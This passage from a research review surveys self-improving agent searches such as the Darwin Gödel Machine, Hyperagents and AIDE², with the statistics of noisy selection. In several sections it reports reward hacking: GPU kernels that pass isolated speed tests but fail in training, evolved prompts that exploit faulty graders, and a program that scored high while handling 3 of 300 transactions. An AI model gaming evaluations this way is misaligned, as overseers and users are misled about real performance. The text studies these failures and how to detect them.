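and its chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50 percent and has four children, one that scores 40 percent and has none, and the starting agent, with 20 percent and one child. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.024, so their chances are about 25, 68 and 6 percent. The second-best agent is the most likely parent because nobody has built on it yet, and even the starting agent keeps a small chance.

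In practice, o1 analyses the parent's logs, although the main text describes the parent as doing this itself. This step, the archive and the rule for choosing parents are all fixed. The o1 prompt includes the benchmark's private tests, which the agent can't see while it works on a task, so a proposal could have leaked the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

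After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the sample of tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full benchmark gives the better estimate because the agent was selected for doing well on the sample.

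Like SICA, the search found better editing tools. It also added several attempts at each task, with another model choosing among them. Two agents in the winner's lineage scored worse than their parents, so a search that discarded every such agent would not have produced this lineage.

The models are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, wrote all the changes and solved the SWE-bench tasks, and o3-mini, from January 2025, solved the Polyglot tasks. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do, but the comparisons between versions of the system are more useful.

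### What the archive and the self-editing add

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one contributes.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

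Self-editing appears to add about ten points, and so does branching from agents other than the best. The version without an archive did much worse, but it is a weak baseline because it has to continue from each new agent even when the last change made the agent worse. The SICA-style version is a fairer baseline for testing the archive.

More direct evidence also suggests that the evolved agents were better at editing code. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the agents produced by the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent of those produced when the starting agent made every change.

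The compared versions ran for the same number of rounds, but their costs differed. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while runs with a fixed editor or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain with equal budgets. The 50 percent figure for SWE-bench also comes from a single run. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so that result seems repeatable.

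Zhang and colleagues then moved the best agents to models and benchmarks that the search had not used.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
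| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to other models. The one evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point with either new model, which only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the improvements generalise across models. Many of the changes found in that search may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

Polyglot also allowed a comparison with an agent designed by hand. The benchmark's creator uses it to test Aider, an open-source coding agent that people had developed against it for over a year. The Darwin Gödel Machine started below Aider and finished well above it, but part of that comparison used tasks that had guided the search, which favours the evolved agent. In a better test, the search used only Python tasks, and its best agent also clearly beat Aider on other programming languages. On SWE-bench,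 the evolved agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but it fell short of the best closed ones.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by measuring how well each agent's own score predicted the best score among its descendants in a finished search tree. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA's.

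Their system judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and everything descended from it. The estimate is

tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent P passes 12 of 20 tasks, but its two children pass only 4 of 20 each. Agent Q passes 8 of 20, and its children pass 11 and 14. On their own scores, P leads by 60 percent to 40. If each agent's results are pooled with those of its children to give a clade score, Q leads by 55 percent to 33, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to build on Q. The clade score had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when calculating it.

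The clade measure also makes each test more useful, because a result for one agent is also evidence about all its ancestors. The system can therefore test agents on one task at a time and stop testing poor ones early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents, with an average of roughly 15 tests each. The system chooses parents by Thompson sampling. It draws a random plausible success rate for each clade, using a wider range for clades with fewer tests, and picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

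Wang and colleagues compared the three systems using newer models, the same starting agent and 800 tests each, though SICA ran into repeated errors after 360. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40.0 percent, SICA's best agent 50.0, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks, which is weak evidence of a better agent. Its saving in computing is clearer, at 517 processor-hours compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, although some of that comes from running tests and edits in parallel.

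In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The starting agent already scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the two were tested on different sets of tasks.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level agent design. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, their agent solved 40.1 percent, and SWE-agent, a leading hand-built agent, solved 39.6 percent with the same model. This is a difference of one task, so the two performed about equally well. The starting agent solved 34.8 percent, about eleven fewer tasks than the evolved agent.

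The paper also proves a theorem that a system that knew every clade's true potential could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine, under assumptions that include proofs that use no resources and a benchmark that people can rerun at will. The real system only estimates that potential, and the theorem doesn't establish how good the estimate is.

### Making the improver editable

If coding ability is a poor guide to an agent's ability to self-improve, another option is to let the search change the improvement procedure itself. This matters most outside coding, because getting better at a task such as reviewing papers doesn't obviously make an agent better at editing its own code.

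In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta-agent rewrites the whole program, including its own part, so there is no longer a fixed o1 step. The first meta-agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. People still set the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

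Across five runs on Polyglot, this system reached a median of 26.7 percent on the full benchmark, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7. Two other tasks gave the new freedom more to do:

- Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. Accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a hand-built reviewer. The zero is misleading, because the starting agent failed to give its answer in the required format. A coin toss would score about 50 percent.
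- Writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used walking tasks, and the final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from using the test's own measure as the reward. The evolved agents nearly always found that the robot should jump.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks. With its fixed instructions rewritten by hand for each task, it reached 59 percent and 0.348, and the remaining gap between it and the editable version was not statistically significant. The editable version therefore matched the hand-adapted one without manual changes for each task.

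One experiment tested whether the meta-agents had become better at improving agents. The researchers took programs evolved on papers and robots, froze their meta-agents, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent that grades olympiad mathematics, a task none of them had seen. The best resulting agents had a median accuracy of 63 percent, compared with zero for runs that started from the original program. Transferring only the evolved meta-agent gave 62 percent, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 10 percent.

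The evolved meta-agents had written themselves a performance tracker and a memory. According to one stored note, generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. These tools are useful in any domain. But the starting agent for mathematics also failed because of its output format, so some of the transferred skill may just be the ability to notice and fix formatting problems.

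The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which the meta-agents could keep changing, the transferred programs reached 64 percent and the original one reached 61 percent, which is not a significant difference. The earlier experience helped the search improve sooner, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the best score the search could reach. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

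### AIDE²: two loops and a hidden score

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, evolves an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE² as two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measure to improve, such as a model's accuracy. It writes new versions until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each rewritten agent then works through tasks in machine learning, heuristic algorithms and scaffold design.

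The two loops use different scores. While it works, the research agent sees only a public score for each attempt. The outer loop judges it by how its final submissions do on private data:

grade = average private score of the submitted solutions over all tasks

An agent therefore gets no credit for fitting its solutions too closely to the public score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score and were rejected only because of their private scores. The budget is also fixed, so a better grade has to come from better use of the money.

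The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of Weco's older research agent. The outer loop used AIDE_human, a production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, and ran it on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

AIDE_human stayed in the outer loop throughout the main run, and the agents it improved never replaced it there. This makes the run closer to ADAS than to SICA, despite the paper's title. The outer agent and the research agent share a basic design, so the system is working on something like its own code, but improving the research agent did not help the outer agent find the next improvement.

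Weco calls the method a tree search. It fits a broad definition of evolutionary search and closely resembles the version with one parent and one child at a time. But it has no population of competing parents and no crossover. The outer agent can read all earlier agents and their grades, yet always edits the best one so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more clearly evolutionary because it also branches from weaker agents.

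At one point the outer agent proposed giving the research agent a more traditional evolutionary search, with separate island populations, migration and crossover. The result scored 0.021 below the current best and was rejected. A single trial of one implementation is weak evidence against the approach.

### What the eight-day run found

The run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. Seven of them became, in turn, the new best agent, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

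The paper then tests agents from the run on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. Each agent's number is the search step that produced it. The table shows the average and one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
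| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE_human | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat its starting point on all four, which is good evidence that the search found something general. Its lead over the hand-built agent, AIDE_human, is less consistent. The two are tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about the size of the uncertainty. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but AIDE_human did no better there than the stripped-down AIDE₀, so it was not a strong baseline. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. The gain there is in reliability, since both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement in every run, while AIDE₀ and AIDE_human each found it at most once.

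The final agent differs from AIDE₀ in several ways:

- AIDE₀ always builds on its best attempt. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort between five styles of solution, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and favours the ones that have worked. Every five steps, it also takes the best attempt and continues it in another style.
- AIDE₀ puts its full history into every prompt. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary, which made prompts 7 to about 50 times smaller by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same money buys more attempts.
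- When at least 15 percent of recent attempts have bugs, AIDE₈₅ adds up to three recurring error messages to its prompts.
- It adds a reminder that private data will decide the final score.

One addition, a rule meant to avoid picking a lucky high score, never changed which attempt the agent chose, because it leaves the ranking the same. AIDE₈₅ also included a patch that stopped one task's scoring script from crashing if even one test case failed. The patch was sensible, but it means that a candidate's code could affect the process that graded it.

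On ALE-Bench, the evolved scaffold more than made up for a weaker model. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the evolved scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. On MLE-Bench, though, the evolved scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

### Less reward hacking, without selecting for it

The paper also measured reward hacking on a kind of task that had not guided the search. Agents wrote GPU kernels, the low-level routines that do a neural network's arithmetic, and tried to make them run faster in an isolated test. The researchers then put each kernel into a real training program. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2 percent faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up.

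The rate was 55 percent for AIDE₀, 39 percent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 percent for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39 percent for the hand-built AIDE_human. There were only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so AIDE₈₅, the final agent, did better than AIDE_human by about three cases. The drop from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is about nine cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. The measure also counts kernels that failed in training for innocent reasons, so the lower rate may partly reflect more reliable code.

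Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which changes caused the fall. The private grade is a plausible cause, since it rewards solutions that still work outside the test the agent can see. If so, a search whose private measure is easier to game might not show the same fall.

### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Weco also ran what it calls an ignition test to find out whether putting an improved agent in the outer loop speeds up the next round of search. If it doesn't, progress will probably slow as the easy improvements run out.

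The team tried to improve AIDE₄₇ with 50-step searches, three with the hand-built AIDE_human in the outer loop, as before, and three with the evolved AIDE₄₇ itself. The average final grade was 0.782 with AIDE_human and 0.780 with AIDE₄₇. The searches run by AIDE₄₇ got close to their final level after about 20 steps and those run by AIDE_human after about 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck.

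So the test is inconclusive. AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse at the job than an agent that took people two years to develop, which is notable because nobody had selected AIDE₄₇ for that job. But there is no sign yet of accelerating gains. A firmer answer would take more runs of each arrangement and a full set of held-out tests for every final agent, which Srikanth and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

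## Is the candidate that wins really better?

Chance can determine the result of each comparison between two candidates in a search, as it can in Weco's ignition test, and the search usually has less data than that test.

### The luckiest of a hundred

Suppose a search produces 100 candidates that would each solve 60 percent of the test tasks on average, but a single evaluation has noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winner should therefore score about 71 percent, 11 points above its true value. A second evaluation of the same candidate would give 60 percent on average.

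Noise of this size is realistic. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports noise of up to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark where an agent does coding and system tasks by typing commands. Each score came from one attempt at each of 53 tasks, so a single task is worth almost two points.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates, but slowly.

| Equally good candidates | Expected excess of the top score, with 4.5 points of noise |
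|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 points |
| 20 | 8.4 points |
| 100 | 11.3 points |
| 1,000 | 14.6 points |
| 10,000 | 17.3 points |

Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 100 candidates is about 5 points above the average. The candidate with the highest score will appear to be about 12 points above the average, but its true lead is only about 2 points, because true differences account for only 16 percent of the variance in the scores. Averaging 16 evaluations of each candidate cuts the noise to 1.1 points and raises the winner's true lead to 4.4 points.

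This is the bell-curve case of Goodhart's law, in which selection still helps on average, so the winner is a reasonable choice. But its score is a poor estimate of how good it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent, for example, scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark than on the tasks that guided the search.

### Noise in the test and luck in the search

Zeng and colleagues ran the largest study of this problem so far. They tested seven evolution methods with six language models on four benchmarks, although not in every combination. Four methods, including GEPA, evolve text such as prompts, memories or "skills" (written advice for a type of task). The other three evolve parts of the scaffold. The researchers completed 1,030 evolution runs, with eight runs of most methods for each model and benchmark. They evaluated each final candidate 8 or 16 times on tasks that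 the search had not used.

Repeating both the search and the test makes it possible to split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of a score = σ² + τ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise, and τ is the run-to-run standard deviation, which reflects real differences in quality between candidates from separate runs of the same method. The researchers estimated σ² from repeated scores of the same candidate. For τ², they took the variance between the runs' average scores and subtracted the evaluation noise left in those averages.

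Evaluation noise ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points, and the run-to-run standard deviation ranged from 0 to 12.3. When GEPA worked with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the run-to-run standard deviation was 7.4 and the evaluation noise was 2.9. The average gain was 12 points, but an individual run could do much better or worse, and testing its final candidate more carefully wouldn't reduce that variation. On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation was evaluation noise, which more testing does reduce.

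Agents that write notes to themselves as they work show a similar spread, even without a population or selection. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated such experiments three times on web-browsing tasks. Adding a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. On one benchmark, the better of two memory methods gained a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. When the tasks came in random order, instead of starting with easier ones as usual, performance fell 4.5 points below that of the agent without a memory.

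### Why a small margin needs 23 runs

Zeng and colleagues also collected 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution. Across these results, the proposed method beat its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one evolution run.

The number of runs needed to detect a true difference of Δ points between two methods is approximately

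N = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84)/Δ)² · (τ² + σ²)

runs of each. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. On Terminal-Bench, the median standard deviation of a single run tested once is 4.1 points, so a 3.4-point difference requires

2 × (2.8/3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23

runs per method. The other three benchmarks need 5, 10 and 19. A difference of 1.2 points, which is at the lower quartile of the published margins, needs 181 runs on Terminal-Bench.

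One evolution run there uses about 43 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), so comparing two methods with 23 runs each would take about two billion tokens before any final testing. Testing each final candidate many times takes fewer tokens overall, because each method then needs only about 3 runs instead of 23. With one run and one test per method, the researchers estimate that the top method in a results table is really the best of the four text-based methods only 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

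### Can a search recognise a good candidate?

The Resolution Hypothesis is that language models propose useful changes but searches fail to identify them. Zeng and colleagues tested this in three ways on Terminal-Bench.

In one experiment, a model wrote 100 skills after studying attempts at ten tasks. An agent then used each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The best skill had a success rate of 57.5 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for the whole pool. But an average of 160 pass/fail attempts can have a standard error of about 4 points, so the best of 100 identical skills could have a lead this large by chance. Simulated pools of equally good skills provide a better comparison. With the best skill chosen separately for each task, the estimated success rate was 3.4 points higher in the real pool than in the simulated ones. Some skills do seem to be useful, but the available gain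 is modest.

The second test used another 100 skills and gave various selection methods one or two attempts per skill on each of eleven tasks. The remaining attempts determined which skills were really better. All the methods picked the better of two skills about as often as a coin toss would. Going by the result of a single attempt was right 49.7 percent of the time. The selection rules from GEPA and from SkillOpt-Lite, a method that evolves a skill document, were right 48.6 percent of the time, and language models that read the full record of an attempt were right 45 to 49 percent of the time.

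The test was severe, though. If one skill succeeds half the time and another 40 percent of the time, comparing one attempt from each will produce a tie half the time. If a coin toss breaks ties, the better skill wins only 55 percent of the time. Searches usually average over several tasks, so they should do somewhat better.

The third test avoids that weakness by using real searches. The researchers took eight runs each of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite with two models and re-evaluated every intermediate candidate on the same 18 validation tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one. The searches had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-evaluation the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4. Unfamiliar tasks can't explain the difference, because the tasks were the same. Each task was worth 5.6 points, so one or two lucky passes were enough to produce the recorded gains.

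Inflated scores can also make a search reject good candidates. In some SkillOpt-Lite runs, an ordinary candidate got a lucky score of around 80 percent, later candidates couldn't beat it, and the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging 16 evaluations per candidate raised the average final test score from 61.4 to 64.4 percent, but required 16 times as much evaluation. Better selection therefore helps, but a gain of only three points suggests that the size of the proposed improvements also limits the search.

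### Where the largest gains came from

Some published gains are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, using three models. They read the evolved prompts and skills, wrote down the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added it to the starting prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, this rule alone recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain.

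The table gives some of their results for GPT-5.4 nano, in percent.

| Benchmark | Start | Evolved | Start plus one rule | Gain after repairing the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 | +6.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 32.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | +1.8 |
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 40.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 | +5.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 29.0 | 56.1 | 28.3 | −1.7 |
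| PUPA (protecting private data) | 73.6 | 91.9 | 92.9 | no fault found |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 50.3 | 58.2 | 53.7 | no fault found |

In most cases, the rule worked around a fault in the evaluator. The SpreadsheetBench grader didn't calculate formulas and treated cells containing them as empty, so the rule told the agent to write plain values. The AIME grader accepted only a bare whole number. In LiveMathematicianBench, 85 questions included the option that a stronger result could be proved, and it was always the right answer. GPT-5.4 nano mostly ignored the short rule about this option but followed the longer evolved version.

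The researchers then fixed the evaluations, for example by accepting correct answers that were worded differently. The median gain of the same evolved candidates fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

GEPA's results partly held up in the audit. Almost all of its gain on AIME disappeared, and about a quarter of its gain on HotpotQA survived with GPT-5.4 nano. The remaining HotpotQA gain comes from finding more of the relevant documents, as does the gain on HoVer. On PUPA, a one-sentence instruction not to copy personal details did as well as the whole evolved prompt. That gain is real, but a person could have written the instruction. GEPA had evolved these prompts for an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the audit doesn't directly re-test GEPA's original figures.

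SpreadsheetBench also provides some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. Under the faulty grader, writing values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found this strategy. Under the repaired grader, it still raised scores by about 6 points, because the software used for the repair can't calculate some formulas, but only 2 of 12 newly evolved candidates used it. Six points is two or three of the 39 validation tasks, a difference that noise can easily hide.

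The study used only models with frozen weights, so it doesn't cover methods that retrain the model. It tested how well searches choose between candidates only on Terminal-Bench. It also didn't test program search with deterministic scores, such as AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics, where a candidate can't win through a lucky evaluation but may still fit the chosen test cases too closely.

### A stricter rule for accepting changes

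The usual rule is to keep a change if the score goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same small dataset and publishes whichever look significant. In experiments with small language models evolving their prompts on 40 questions, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run when no large improvement was available. On fresh questions, 72 to 100 percent of these changes did not help.

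PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. The current candidate and the new one answer the same questions, and the new one starts with a stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new candidate is right, halved when only the current one is right, and otherwise unchanged. The search accepts the new candidate only if the stake reaches 20. If the new candidate is no better, the stake is at most as likely to rise as to fall, so it doesn't grow on average and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even though the search can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

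The experiments included a deliberately harmful instruction that the search could remove. PACE accepted that removal, the one real improvement, and almost nothing else. But PACE accepts a change only after at least eight wins in a row, or ten wins with one loss. If each of the 40 questions counts once, that is a lead of at least 20 percentage points, so a real gain of 3 points would almost never pass. The guarantee also applies to each change separately, so 100 useless proposals could still lead to up to five false acceptances on average.

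### Evolution at equal cost

An evolutionary search can find a real improvement and still not be justified, if asking the model many times would have done as well. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution with independent sampling, in which a model writes each program from the task description alone and the best one wins. Each of three evolutionary systems was run 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 programs per run.

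Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by letting each generate the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt also contains the parent program and part of the archive, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5 percent higher in 12 of the 15 pairings. It was 23 to 28 percent higher in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal in that problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

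The paper often attributes evolution's apparent advantage to how the search budget is counted, but its figures support this less strongly than it suggests. After the team excluded programs that exploited faults in the scoring, evolution led by an average of 9 percent when both methods produced the same number of programs, and 7 percent when they used the same number of tokens. Most of the pairings were close by either measure. The largest correction came from a scheduling program that scored five times as high as the sampling baseline while handling only 3 of 300 transactions.

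These leads are probably underestimates, because evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, while sampling had mostly levelled off. Evolution led by an average of 30 percent on three of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The value of selection therefore depends on both the task and the model. Similarly, in architecture search, random search did well only where good designs were common.

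Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for scaffolds on Terminal-Bench in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. When test results were unavailable, a model that attempted each task five times and chose its own best answer solved 72.3 percent of tasks on average, while five rounds of scaffold evolution reached 67.4 percent. A single attempt with the starting scaffold did slightly better than evolution, at 68.2 percent. They also evolved scaffolds on some tasks with access to test results, then tried them on 34 unseen tasks. The average on the unseen tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after evolution.

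The search ran for only five rounds, compared with 80 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It produced no gain here, but an evolved scaffold that did help could be reused without repeating the search, while repeated sampling takes extra compute on every task. The results were much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with detailed feedback. When the agent could rewrite its scaffold while playing, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 within the same limit on actions.

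### What a better average can hide

An agent's average score can rise while it gets worse at some tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examined 16 agents evolved by four methods, including GEPA and the hyperagents approach. The study used two scaffolds and two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and one about banking customer service, and tried every task eight times.

Eleven of the 16 agents had a higher average success rate than their starting agent. All 16 solved some tasks that the starting agent had never solved in eight attempts, but also failed every attempt at some tasks that it had solved. One agent's average on the banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, with 13 tasks newly solved and 10 no longer solved.

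Some of this turnover is noise. An agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57 percent of the time. If such an agent were compared with itself, the task would appear "lost" about a quarter of the time and "gained" just as often. The audit is still a useful warning to anyone replacing a working agent, because the average doesn't show which users will be worse off.

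Eight of the 11 agents with better averages also cost more per attempt. Some still saved money overall because they needed fewer attempts to solve as many tasks. Ten of the 16 agents had better averages on tasks kept out of the search.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Seven of the eight agents evolved on banking tasks solved fewer distinct tasks on a second customer-service benchmark, while seven of the eight evolved on Terminal-Bench solved more on a second coding benchmark. Average success rates often moved in the opposite direction from the number of distinct tasks solved, so neither measure can replace the other.

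The team also used its findings to design a new method, which had the highest average in all four settings. But it beat the next-best method by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, with one search per setting. Zeng and colleagues estimate that confirming differences that small on Terminal-Bench could take well over 100 runs per method.

### Gains that survive a change of model

An evolved agent also has to keep working when its owner replaces the language model inside it. VeRO, a system from Scale AI, lets a coding agent repeatedly edit and test another agent. VeRO saves every version, limits the number of tests and hides the final test questions. *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* (Siegel, 2026) summarises 105 of these runs. Each run mostly edits one agent in sequence, with at most eight evaluations, so it is a much simpler search than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

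In *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), the agents being improved used GPT-4.1 mini. The best set-up raised their average score across five benchmarks from 50 to 61 percent. On GAIA, which requires many steps and tools, the score rose from 7 to 26 percent, while scores on mathematics and science questions hardly changed. Larger budgets didn't help on those two either, probably because the model's own reasoning limited the scores.

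The GAIA result may be somewhat inflated. The paper lists 87 validation questions for GAIA but no separate test set, so the researchers probably used the same questions to choose the best version and to report its score. If eight versions were equally good, with success rates near 20 percent, luck could raise the best score on 87 questions by about 6 points at most, which would still leave a large improvement.

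The team then put other models into some of the best agents. An agent that had improved at retail customer service on GPT-4.1 mini also gained 24 points on GPT-4.1 and 22 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent evolved for GAIA gained 7 points on GPT-4.1 but lost 6 on Gemini Flash. Siegel reports that new tools and workflows carried over well, while prompt edits were less reliable and sometimes made the agent worse. The paper's transfer table doesn't separate these kinds of change, so readers can't use it to check this claim. If Siegel is right, the unreliability of prompt edits is a practical problem, because they made up more than half of all changes.

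The experiments repeated each search three times but didn't repeat the evaluations of each version. Ursekar and colleagues recommend doing so in future work.

### Picking winners by hand

People who design AI components by hand also choose winners from noisy tests. If a team tests 20 equally good variants with 4.5 points of noise, it should expect the winning score to be about 8 points too high. Testing 20 variants instead of 100 removes only about a quarter of the inflation.

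When there is a good reason for a change, engineers can check more than the total score. For example, the engineer who added re-ranking to the document pipeline could check whether the questions that prompted the change were now answered correctly. Searches like GEPA can use some of the same evidence, but they still rely on the score to decide what to keep.

An automated search can record every candidate it tries, which lets anyone who sees the winning score estimate how much of it may be luck. A team working by hand may not record the variants it dropped. Published work by human researchers has a similar weakness, since the nine papers in Zeng and colleagues' survey mostly report single scores.

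Little direct evidence shows which approach produces more reliable winners. Ursekar and colleagues list the lack of human baselines among VeRO's main limitations. With either approach, a held-out test gives an unbiased score only if the team has already made its final choice. If the team picks another variant after seeing a disappointing result, the test becomes part of the selection.

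## What happens when a candidate can score well without doing the task?

Retesting a candidate usually lowers a lucky score. A flaw in the evaluator is harder to notice, because a candidate that benefits from it gets the same false score every time. Many published gains from evolved prompts came from working around faulty graders, though the agents in those cases often still did the task. In worse cases, a candidate gets a perfect score for a program that does nothing useful.

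Selection depends only on the score, so it can favour candidates that don't do the task, even without any intention to cheat. Suppose one new candidate in 10,000 happens to hit a flaw in the scoring that gives it full marks. An engineer who tries 20 variants has a 0.2 percent chance of hitting the flaw, while a search that tries 20,000 has an 86 percent chance. In this heavy-tailed case of Goodhart's law, the candidate that hits the flaw outscores candidates that do the task and becomes a parent.

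### Cases from before language models

A flaw in the evaluator is often easier for a search to find than a real solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of searches that ended in unexpected ways. It includes only the best stories from 90 submissions, so it can't be used to estimate how often evaluators fail, but it is useful for learning how they fail and how people noticed.

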